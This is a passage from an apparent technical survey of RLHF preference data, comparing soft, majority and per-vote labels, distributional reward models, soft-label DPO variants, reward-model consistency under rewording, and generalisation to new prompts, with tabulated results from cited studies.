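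The difference matters most when two qualities conflict. Suppose 75% of people prefer the longer of two equally correct responses, and 90% prefer the correct one of two equally long responses. With soft labels, length is worth ln 3, or 1.10 points, and correctness is worth ln 9, or 2.20, so the reward model will rank a short, correct response above a long, wrong one. If each label is instead the majority of many votes, the longer response always wins the first kind of pair and the correct response always wins the second, so the labels no longer show that people care more about correctness.

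Single votes preserve this information too, because about three quarters of them would favour the longer response. Treating every vote as a separate training example gives the same total loss as using soft labels if each pair has the same number of votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared the two methods on image labels. With the full set of votes for each image, they performed about equally well. Both had a calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for majority labels. With only a few votes per image, methods that trained on individual votes matched the annotators' distribution better than soft labels did in all 12 comparisons.

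### Reward models trained on every vote

Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on preference data. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every vote as a separate example. They measured the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher, using 500 held-out pairs per dataset.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
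|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Training on all votes made the models less confident on both agreed pairs and ties. Zhang and colleagues report that confidence on disputed pairs stayed close to confidence on agreed ones, whichever labels the models were trained on. But a second type of reward model, which predicts ratings, scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on agreed pairs, 1.22 on disputed pairs and 0.86 on ties when trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings.

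In theory, soft labels should teach a model to score the two responses in an evenly disputed pair almost equally. This works on new pairs only if the model can tell from the text which ones people will disagree about, and these models mostly could not.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't distinguish a pair that leaves all annotators indifferent from one that splits them evenly between strong opposing preferences, because the best-fitting difference in scores is zero in both cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained distributional reward models, which predict how rewards vary between people. Their main version gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ. It counts a difference between two rewards as a tie if it is within 0.5 of zero, a slight preference if it is 0.5 to 1.5, and a strong preference if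 it is larger. They train the model so that its predicted share of each answer matches the share of annotators who gave it.

To find disputes, the researchers computed

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

and treated low values as signs of disagreement. They tuned λ on 500 other pairs. The table reports how well each model detected strongly disputed pairs, using AUROC. This is the chance that a random disputed pair looks more disputed to the model than a random pair of the other kind, and guessing gives 0.5.

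| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Keeping the disagreement helped the models detect disputes, with the best distributional model improving AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset. It did not help them predict which response people preferred. The mean-and-variance model gained only 0.001 in accuracy on both datasets, and training an ordinary reward model on all votes lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points, which could be chance with 500 test pairs.

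Even detection of disputed pairs is weak. Suppose 11% of pairs are strongly disputed, as in MultiPref, and a team uses a model with an AUROC of 0.615 to flag the 11% it scores as most disputed. Only about one flagged pair in five would be strongly disputed, assuming the scores for strongly disputed pairs and for the rest follow bell curves of equal width.

A simpler detector might do nearly as well. Nemotron, a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.400 on MultiPref when the researchers treated narrow score gaps as signs of a dispute. Treating wide gaps as signs of a dispute would have given 0.600. The researchers did not train a policy with any of these reward models, so the experiment can't show whether detecting disputes leads to better responses.

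Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a problem with learning variance from choices alone. A mean difference of 1 with a combined spread of 1 implies that 84% of people prefer the first response, but so does a difference of 2 with a spread of 2. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cut-offs for ties and strong preferences help set the scale. Fang and colleagues set it with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. They report better reward models and better policies after PPO. However, the extra labels come from other reward models or judges' ratings, so the gains may come partly from this outside information about quality.

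A bell curve also fits some disagreements badly. If half the annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, the curve peaks at 3, a rating that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that can predict several peaks, and finds that the model does so more often when people disagree more strongly.

### Soft labels in DPO

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) did train policies, and compared two ways of using soft labels in DPO. One is cDPO from section 3, with each pair's own soft label in place of a fixed error rate. Its loss is lowest when the gap matches the soft label, as in the 3-to-1 example. The other, geometric-averaged DPO (GDPO), multiplies the gap by a factor that depends on the soft label p:

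$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,\Delta\big)$$

For a 3-to-1 vote, the factor is 0.5. The scores still move apart without limit, but the initial gradient is half that of a unanimous pair. An even split has a factor of zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. GDPO is therefore closer to a gradual agreement filter than to a way of representing minority opinions. The paper describes its choice of a larger β for GDPO as "implicit filtering".

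The soft labels came from a language model, PaLM 2-L, rather than from human votes. It scored each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave each response. On the original datasets, most labels were close to either certainty or an even split, so the researchers made more closely matched pairs by pairing the preferred responses with new ones from PaLM 2-L. They also created a dataset of everyday plans, such as how to go and see a film, and two variants with fewer confident labels.

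They trained a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, on each dataset. The table shows how often its responses beat PaLM 2-L's, with PaLM 2-L as the judge. Ordinary DPO used the same labels, rounded to a winner and a loser.

| Training data | Before DPO | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 16.2 | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Anthropic helpful | 62.6 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic harmless | 62.8 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
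| Plans | 47.7 | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plans, no labels of 0.8 or above | 47.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |
| Plans, mostly low-confidence labels | 47.7 | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |

GDPO beat ordinary DPO on all six datasets, by 1.5 to 2.7 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the advantage was consistent across datasets and also appeared with two sizes of Gemma, a different family of models. A more serious concern is that PaLM 2-L both supplied the soft labels and judged the outputs. GDPO was therefore trained on the judge's confidence about each pair, which ordinary DPO wasn't trained on. People agreed with PaLM 2-L on 81.3% of 861 pairs of plans, but those plans came from other models, so this check didn't compare GDPO with DPO.

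The cDPO results are more surprising because cDPO follows the soft labels most faithfully. On average, it was the best at predicting PaLM 2-L's preferences between plans, including plans by models absent from the training data. On those plans, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94% to between 62% and 66%. Yet cDPO's own plans were much worse than DPO's. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. A policy with modest reward gaps stays closer to its starting point, so its most likely response may still be a common but mediocre one. The settings may also have contributed, because the researchers tried several values of β for DPO and GDPO on this task but gave cDPO the same value as DPO.

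The researchers then flipped some of the labels on the planning data.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| cDPO | 76.0 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 70.6 |
| GDPO | 85.5 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 81.1 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, GDPO still beat DPO, but it lost 4.4 points while DPO lost 3.6. The paper presents this as evidence that GDPO mitigates noise, but GDPO's lead was slightly smaller with the noise than without it. Flipping a soft label also differs from adding careless votes. A flip turns a label of 0.95 into 0.05, which pushes almost as hard in the wrong direction, whereas a few careless votes would only pull the label towards 0.5.

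A soft label also doesn't measure how much better a response is. All four annotators might prefer a response only because it avoids a typo. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives DPO the difference between the two responses' ratings. Its methods had higher average win rates than DPO on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard across three base models. This supports keeping information about quality gaps, which a team can collect from a single rater.

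### One model still has to choose

Even if disagreement reflects real differences in taste, a deployed model usually gives each user one response. Chua and colleagues warn that training designed for diverse preferences can still collapse several acceptable answers into one.

With a 3-to-1 soft label, the DPO loss is lowest when β times the change in the log-odds of A over B equals ln 3. With β = 1, the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of 3, so a policy that started out equally likely to write either response would match the vote. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so the same policy would almost never write B, the response that a quarter of the annotators preferred.

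Soft labels can still improve the single response by preserving the relative importance of different qualities, as in the example of length and correctness. Serving the minority requires other methods, such as asking users what they want or adapting to each user. Zhang and colleagues suggest using distributional reward models to find disputed pairs, so that a team can remove them or handle them separately. For example, a team could write a rule for ambiguous prompts instead of letting the majority of annotators decide.

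### Careless votes in the target

Soft labels record annotators' mistakes as well as their opinions. In the slip dataset, the average soft label would be 0.84, as though 16% of people preferred the worse response. Errors that are equally common on every kind of pair don't change the ranking (section 3). But if annotators read long responses less carefully, for example, the labels will understate the importance of whatever distinguishes those responses.

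A few votes per pair are not enough to tell the cases apart. In the slip dataset, 38% of pairs would get a 3-to-1 vote for the better response. Where everyone is indifferent, half of all pairs would get a 3-to-1 vote in one direction or the other. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studied labels for hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges the same problem with three annotators, because the dissenter in a 2-to-1 split may have misread the post. The paper suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that majority labels could also make RLHF reward models overconfident on disputed items.

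Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, respond by estimating which annotators are careless. Their method assumes that each pair has a true answer (A, B or a tie). It alternates between estimating those answers from the votes, giving reliable annotators more influence, and re-estimating each annotator's reliability from the answers. It drops pairs whose estimated answer is a tie and gives disputed pairs less weight in DPO, though even a pair with evenly split votes keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods.

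The method judges annotators' reliability by how well their answers match those that other annotators' votes support. It can therefore remove a minority preference along with the noise, just as the dismissals in section 5 can.

### Soft labels in text classification

Soft and majority labels are easier to compare in text classification, where researchers can check a model's predictions directly against people's votes. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones. The model found 60.8% of these with majority labels and 70.6% with soft labels. The two versions also had different training objectives, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

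*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that, in detecting sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought models' predictions closer to annotators' votes on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as disputed than the annotators did. If the same happened with preference data, a reward model would become less certain about pairs on which people clearly agree, as Zhang and colleagues' models did when trained on every vote. Ali and colleagues' toxicity experiment did train policies, and averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all.

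### Matching the spread of human answers

Distributional alignment goes further than soft labels on pairs by training a language model to give different answers in the same proportions as people do. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tests whether this match carries over to new questions, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and two datasets of human answers. One, OpinionQA, contains 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys. The other comes from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books.

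On OpinionQA, Jo measured the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one, counting errors as larger when the answers were further apart on the scale. The average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on unseen questions, almost as low as the 0.12 on training questions. Much of the improvement may come from the model becoming less certain overall. Adjusting its temperature, a single setting that controls how varied all its answers are, reduced the distance to 0.17 without teaching it anything about the questions.

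Jo also trained the model on one survey topic at a time and tested it on the others. Nearly every combination improved, with some of the largest gains between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. Results on *Family Feud* were weaker. On unseen questions, the distance from the human distribution fell by only 0.07, to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means no overlap, and the model still gave no matching answer to about 20% of the questions.

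Accuracy on most of the MMLU general-knowledge topics Jo examined fell after training on OpinionQA but rose after training on *Family Feud*. However, the *Family Feud* model got worse at writing. It cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without the punchline. It may have learned to stop early because its training answers were only a few words long, not because it was trained to match people's disagreements.

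## Whether the trained models behave more consistently

The claim about consistency has the least evidence of the three in section 1. No published experiment appears to have varied agreement among human annotators and measured how consistently the trained policy behaved. The closest studies examine how reward models respond to rewording, how much models differ between training runs, and how training on contradictory answers affects a policy.

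### Four kinds of consistency

| What should stay the same | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| A reward model's verdict when someone rewords the responses | Score each pair before and after rewording and count how often the same response wins |
| A policy's answer when someone rewords the prompt | Ask each question in several wordings and count how often two wordings get equivalent answers |
| A policy's answer when someone repeats the prompt | Sample several answers to the same prompt and count how often two are equivalent |
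| Behaviour across random seeds | Run the same training several times and compare the models prompt by prompt |

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, write the first as an equation, with tildes for the reworded text and 𝟙 equal to 1 if the bracket is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,A) > r(x,B)\big] = \mathbb{1}\big[r(\tilde x,\tilde A) > r(\tilde x,\tilde B)\big]$$

The second and third are easy to confuse, because a policy that samples its answers will vary even if nobody rewords the prompt. For yes-or-no questions, section 2's formula for annotators separates them. If the policy answers "yes" with probability pᵢ under wording i, then

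$$\text{agreement within a wording} - \text{agreement between wordings} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

If a policy answers "yes" 70% of the time under every wording, two of its answers match 58% of the time whether the wording is the same or different, so rewording has no effect. If it always answers "yes" under 70% of the wordings and always "no" under the rest, agreement between wordings is still 58%, but agreement within a wording is 100%. To account for such random variation, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) runs each language-model judge five times on unchanged prompts before measuring the effect of rewording.

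For the fourth kind, let q_s(x) be the share of samples in which the model from training run s behaves a certain way on prompt x, such as refusing to answer. The measure is the correlation across prompts between q_s(x) and q_t(x) for two runs s and t.

It is unreasonable to expect a perfect score on some of these tests, because people contradict themselves even on identical content (section 2). *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* also cites earlier work in which rewording the guidelines lowered annotators' kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same.

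### From contradictory labels to an erratic policy

The argument that agreement improves consistency is that conflicting preferences can teach a model to respond to irrelevant differences between prompts. For example, two prompts might ask how to boil an egg, with only the second including the word "please". One annotator prefers the short answer to the first prompt, and another prefers the long answer to the second. A reward model can fit both labels by learning that "please" calls for a long answer, and the policy then learns to give short or long answers depending on that word.

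But the reward model may not learn this. If it treats the two prompts as the same, the contradictory labels cancel out. It is more likely to rely on "please" if it has enough capacity and training time to memorise individual examples.

With limited data, a model can also give incidental features some weight by chance. The amount depends on the effective size of the dataset (section 3), which can fall when agreement rises.

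To illustrate, take the team from section 3 with 3,000 labels. Suppose that after training on 3,000 pairs with one label each, incidental features outweigh the real difference in quality on 2.3% of wordings. If their effect follows a bell curve and varies independently between wordings, the other two datasets would give these results:

| Training data | Wrong labels | Worth in clean pairs | Verdicts that differ between two wordings |
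|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 16% | 1,387 | 4% |
| Majority of three | 6.9% | 744 | 13% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 0.7% | 581 | 18% |

The labels with the highest agreement produce the least consistent reward model because the team spent its budget on fewer pairs. This ranking could change where filtering preserves more information, as it does for the very predictable labels in section 3.

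An unreliable reward also need not produce an erratic policy, because training can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of annotators prefer (section 7). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms that people like about equally, where the best policy would use one of them nearly all the time.

If 60% of annotators prefer one of two answers, two annotators agree 52% of the time, barely more than chance. With the same starting point and β = 0.1 as in section 7's example, the trained policy chooses the more popular answer 98% of the time, and two of its samples agree 97% of the time. If the split were closer, chance variation in the labels could decide which answer wins. Policies trained on two different datasets would then each be very consistent across repeated samples but disagree with each other.

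### Reward models and rewording

Wu and colleagues altered RewardBench's test pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrasing or typing errors, and others were artificial, such as adding quotation marks or misleading comments in code. Top-ranked reward models lost accuracy under many of these changes, sometimes falling below 50%.

In RewardBench's maths problems, correct answers always put the result in a box, and incorrect ones always put it under a heading. Wu and colleagues suspected that reward models favour the format that usually accompanies correct answers, so they swapped the two formats. Accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Higher annotator agreement would not remove this bias, because a reward model can learn it from labels that are all correct.

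They also trained their own reward model on HelpSteer2, whose published labels show high agreement (section 5). A second version used the same human labels but added a penalty for scoring a response y differently from its paraphrase ỹ:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here, s is the human rating and α sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows each version's accuracy on the original pairs and how many points it lost on the altered ones.

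| RewardBench category | Standard, accuracy | Standard, points lost | With penalty, accuracy | With penalty, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 15.3 | 90.5 | 7.9 |
| Chat-Hard | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.4 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 9.2 | 78.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 20.7 | 84.9 | 15.8 |

The standard model's losses show that high measured agreement in the labels does not guarantee a stable reward model. However, much of HelpSteer2's agreement came from filtering the labels, and no version was trained on the unfiltered ones, so it is unknown whether lower agreement would have made the losses worse. The penalty reduced the losses in every category without changing the human labels. It lowered accuracy on the original pairs but raised it on the altered pairs in every category except Safety.

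The averages include some very artificial changes, but paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy on Chat by 5.0 points, from 93.6% to 88.6%. Between 5% and 18% of the verdicts could have changed, because wrong verdicts that became right would offset right ones that became wrong.

Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses and to select responses for training a policy. Responses obtained with the more stable reward model won up to 59% of comparisons judged by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases. The comparisons measured answer quality, and the researchers did not test whether the trained policy answered reworded prompts more consistently.

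Two other methods build consistency into training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) includes a DPO baseline that uses the model's answer to a plain prompt as the chosen response and its answer to an altered version of that prompt as the rejected one, so no annotator has to compare them. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) translates prompts into Chinese and back, and uses the consistency of the policy's preferences as a training signal when some labels may be wrong.

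### Responding to differences that matter

A reward model that ignored the prompt would be unaffected by rewording it, and a policy that gave nearly the same answer to everything would also look very consistent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which RLHF made summaries more alike, both for the same prompt and across prompts. It also cites evidence that annotators favour text that a base model finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A perfectly estimated reward would preserve that shared preference. This loss of variety is not inevitable, since the paper finds that some models are more varied than the text they should match, but a filter can contribute to it, as DMAPO's slight loss of topic variety in section 6 suggests.

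A test of consistency therefore needs some prompts that look alike but call for different answers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built one from four existing datasets. (They are a different team from the Shen group that flipped labels in section 3.) For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models, and the other asks about additive models. Each comes with its own correct response. If I_A and I_B are the prompts and R_A and R_B their responses, the test measures how often each of these holds:

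$$\text{response consistency:}\quad r(I_A,R_A) > r(I_A,R_B)$$

$$\text{instruction consistency:}\quad r(I_A,R_A) > r(I_B,R_A)$$

| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Standard reward models | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| People | 82.8 | 81.7 |

The reward models, built from LLaMA-7B, scored 75.6% on ordinary preference pairs from the same four datasets. They had evidently learned the general features of a good response, but were barely able to match a response to the correct one of two similar prompts. The human figures are majority votes among three of the paper's authors on 100 examples, so a single annotator would probably score somewhat lower.

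The instruction test is a partly unfair measure of the reward models. Bradley-Terry training compares responses to the same prompt, so it never determines how scores for different prompts relate. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to I_B would leave all the training comparisons unchanged but could reverse the result of the test. The response test doesn't have this problem, and it still shows a gap of 29 points between reward models and people.

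To test whether this affects a policy, Shen and colleagues trained one policy with a standard reward model and another with a reward model also trained on contrasting prompts. People rated the policies' answers to 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

| Reward model | Usefulness | Relevance | Factuality | MT-Bench, one turn | MT-Bench, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
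| Standard | 50.9% | 92.4% | 49.1% | 3.44 | 2.39 |
| Trained on contrasting prompts | 57.8% | 92.2% | 50.0% | 3.89 | 3.18 |

Usefulness rose by about seven points, while relevance and factuality hardly changed. This is good evidence that a reward model's weaknesses can carry over to the policy, although the better reward model was also trained on extra examples. The experiment did not vary annotator agreement or the wording of the questions put to the policies, so it doesn't show whether the more useful policy was also more consistent.

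### Different seeds, same labels

Some variation between models doesn't come from differences in labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained five copies of the T5 language model with different random seeds, then trained each copy as a reward model five times, again with different seeds. They did this for three model sizes and several tasks. The 25 reward models in each set had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues.

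The models nevertheless disagreed about new responses. When two reward models from different pre-training runs chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, whereas random picks would differ 94% of the time. Some of these disagreements may have been between equally good responses. But reward models from other pre-training runs gave the chosen responses significantly lower scores, so the differences weren't all trivial. The disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of the reward models, especially with a weak KL penalty.

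All 25 models learned from the same preference data, so differences in annotator agreement can't explain why they diverged. Cleaner or more plentiful labels might narrow the gap, but part of it comes from pre-training, before the model sees any preferences. Policies show a similar pattern. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that refusal rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 between policies that differed only in their post-training seed, but at 0.811 when the pre-training seed also differed.

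Agreement between runs can also come from shared mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a case where every reward model in a group gave a high score to a long reply that failed to answer the user's question. Combining reward models reduced errors that only some of them made, but not errors they all shared.

Random seeds also complicate comparisons of high-agreement and low-agreement training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores varied between runs of the same recipe about twice as much as the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 points would suggest. Gooding and Mansoor did only one run per dataset, so such variation could easily look like an effect of agreement in their study.

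### Policies trained on contradictory answers

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to the missing one in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took survey questions whose most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and wrote 25 rewordings of each question. They then varied, from 0% to 100%, the share of training examples that carried the first group's answer. The labels agree perfectly at 0% and 100% and contradict each other most often at 50%.

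Each of three base models first learned to imitate the answers. Some then continued with DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt), or both.

On questions covered in training, the policies exaggerated whatever majority the data contained, as the earlier example of a 60–40 split would predict. For Llama-3.1-8B on the party questions, the policy's share of majority-side answers was on average 12 points higher than the share in the data, out of a possible 25. This score counts answers across questions, so it doesn't measure whether the policy gives the same answer to every rewording of one question.

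A second test comes closer to measuring consistency. The researchers added a statement to the prompt that attributed the other party's answer to some source. They then took the answers that had matched the policy's favoured party and measured the share that changed to the other party's, called the flip rate. The table shows the flip rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with two-stage training before the slash and three-stage after it.

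| Leaning after the first stage | Neutral at the end | Republican at the end | Democratic at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21% / 13% | 2% / 4% | 9% / 14% |
| Republican | 4% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 5% |
| Democratic | 1% / 1% | 2% / 1% | 2% / 2% |

Policies that began with mostly one-sided labels changed at most 5% of these answers, even if later training made them neutral. Those that began with balanced labels changed up to 21%. This supports part of the proposed chain, since contradictory labels early in training left the policy more likely to change its answers. However, the result covers one model and multiple-choice questions, and the first stage was imitation rather than preference training.

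The more consistent policies had also started by learning one party's answers. A team could get the same consistency by dismissing every annotator from the other party. An agreement filter might not produce it, because it would remove the disputed questions, so the policy would have no labels for them.

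## Whether the gains hold on new prompts

A model generalises if what it learned also works on cases unlike its training data. In RLHF, the reward model must accurately score prompts and responses that no annotator compared, and the policy must then answer new prompts well. A test is in-distribution if its items come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from elsewhere. For a reward model trained on Reddit posts, a test on news articles is out-of-distribution.

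A reward model can be accurate on test pairs and still produce a poor policy. Test pairs usually contain responses that other models wrote, but in reinforcement learning the reward model has to score the policy's own responses. Accuracy also depends only on which response scores higher, but the size of the difference affects the policy's training.

### What a filter adds and what it removes

Higher agreement could help on new prompts because consistent labels make the intended rule easier to learn. For example, if people prefer answers that name their sources, a model needs fewer pairs to learn this when few labels contradict it, and the rule applies to any topic. Memorising contradictory labels doesn't help the model with new prompts.

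But discarding disputed pairs also changes the mix of topics in the data. Suppose a fifth of the pairs concern politics, and that 60% of annotators prefer the more popular response on those pairs, compared with 90% on the rest. Three annotators will be unanimous on 28% of the political pairs and 73% of the others, so keeping only unanimous pairs cuts the share of politics from 20% to 9%. With five annotators, it falls below 4%. Within each topic, the filter also removes many close calls and leaves pairs with obvious differences, such as bad grammar (section 4). Learning to spot these differences helps little once the policy writes only grammatical responses.

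In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) bound a policy's generalisation error by a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, provided the data covers the relevant features well enough. Filtering the data reduces n, which loosens the bound, and may also break the coverage condition. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in those features. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves a related result for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers: the model handles a new mix of problems if they need only solution methods that were common enough in training.

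Shen and colleagues' comparison of datasets also suggests that coverage matters. Reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF scored higher on RewardBench than those trained on 140,000 from Anthropic's HH. At every sample size, UltraFeedback was the best source for chat, HH for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. For reward models with at least a billion parameters, pairs whose two responses differed most in meaning were about as useful as the same number of random pairs. Responses can differ in meaning without differing in quality, so this result may not hold for pairs selected for a quality gap.

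### Ambiguous examples in text classification

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, found that ambiguous examples can improve performance on new data. They trained a classifier, RoBERTa-large, on four datasets and recorded the probability p_e that it gave each example's label after each of E passes through the data. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability:

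$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

They called examples with high variability "ambiguous" and those with low confidence and low variability "hard to learn". They then trained new classifiers on a third of the data, selected in different ways. The table shows accuracy for three of the datasets, on test items from the same source and on items from a new one. In WinoGrande, the classifier chooses which of two nouns fits a gap. In SNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question.

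| Training examples | WinoGrande, same | WinoGrande, new | SNLI, same | SNLI, new | QNLI, same | QNLI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 60.4 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4 | 83.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 62.0 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 | 92.2 | 63.5 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

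Training on the most ambiguous third of the data beat training on the full dataset on every new source, by 1.6 to 2.2 points. But these examples were ambiguous for the classifier, and people may not have disagreed about them. On SNLI examples with five human labels, annotator agreement rose with the classifier's confidence, and variability added little information beyond that.

An agreement filter is therefore closer to selecting the highest-confidence examples than to selecting the least ambiguous ones. On WinoGrande, a model trained on the highest-confidence examples did worse on both tests than one trained on a random third of the data. This supports the worry about strict filters, but the result comes from only one dataset.

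Ambiguous examples also weren't enough by themselves. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than chance. It learned once they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

The datasets were fairly clean, which probably helped. A detector trained on flipped labels flagged only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 examples and about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 as mislabeled. In preference data, wrong labels could make up much more of the low-confidence group. For example, a new reward model trained on the pairs that ten reward models had ranked contrary to their labels did worse than guessing (section 6).

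Experiments on preference data have had mixed results. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on Reddit posts and tested them on news summaries, where neither high-agreement data nor data with a spread of agreement levels did better overall. A mild filter helped in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and leaving out difficult pairs helped in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, though those pairs were closer to "hard to learn" than to "ambiguous". The closest parallel is Meta's content-moderation experiment, where a small set of disputed examples was enough. However, experts had labelled those examples, so labelling mistakes were less likely.

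### Reward-model accuracy and the trained policy

Even if agreement improves a reward model's accuracy on new prompts, the policy may not benefit. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) directly tested the link between reward model accuracy and policy performance in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users, and in most categories the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Leading models score at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the format, because random guessing is right 25% of the time instead of 50%.

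The researchers used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests. The reward models' average results on these tests correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. The policy's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
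|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately weak, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 | 49.8, 39.7 and 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point difference in accuracy had almost no effect on the policy. The least accurate produced a policy scoring 60.2, and the most accurate produced one scoring 59.8. The three most accurate reward models overall came from a different lineage and improved the policy by at most 2.3 points.

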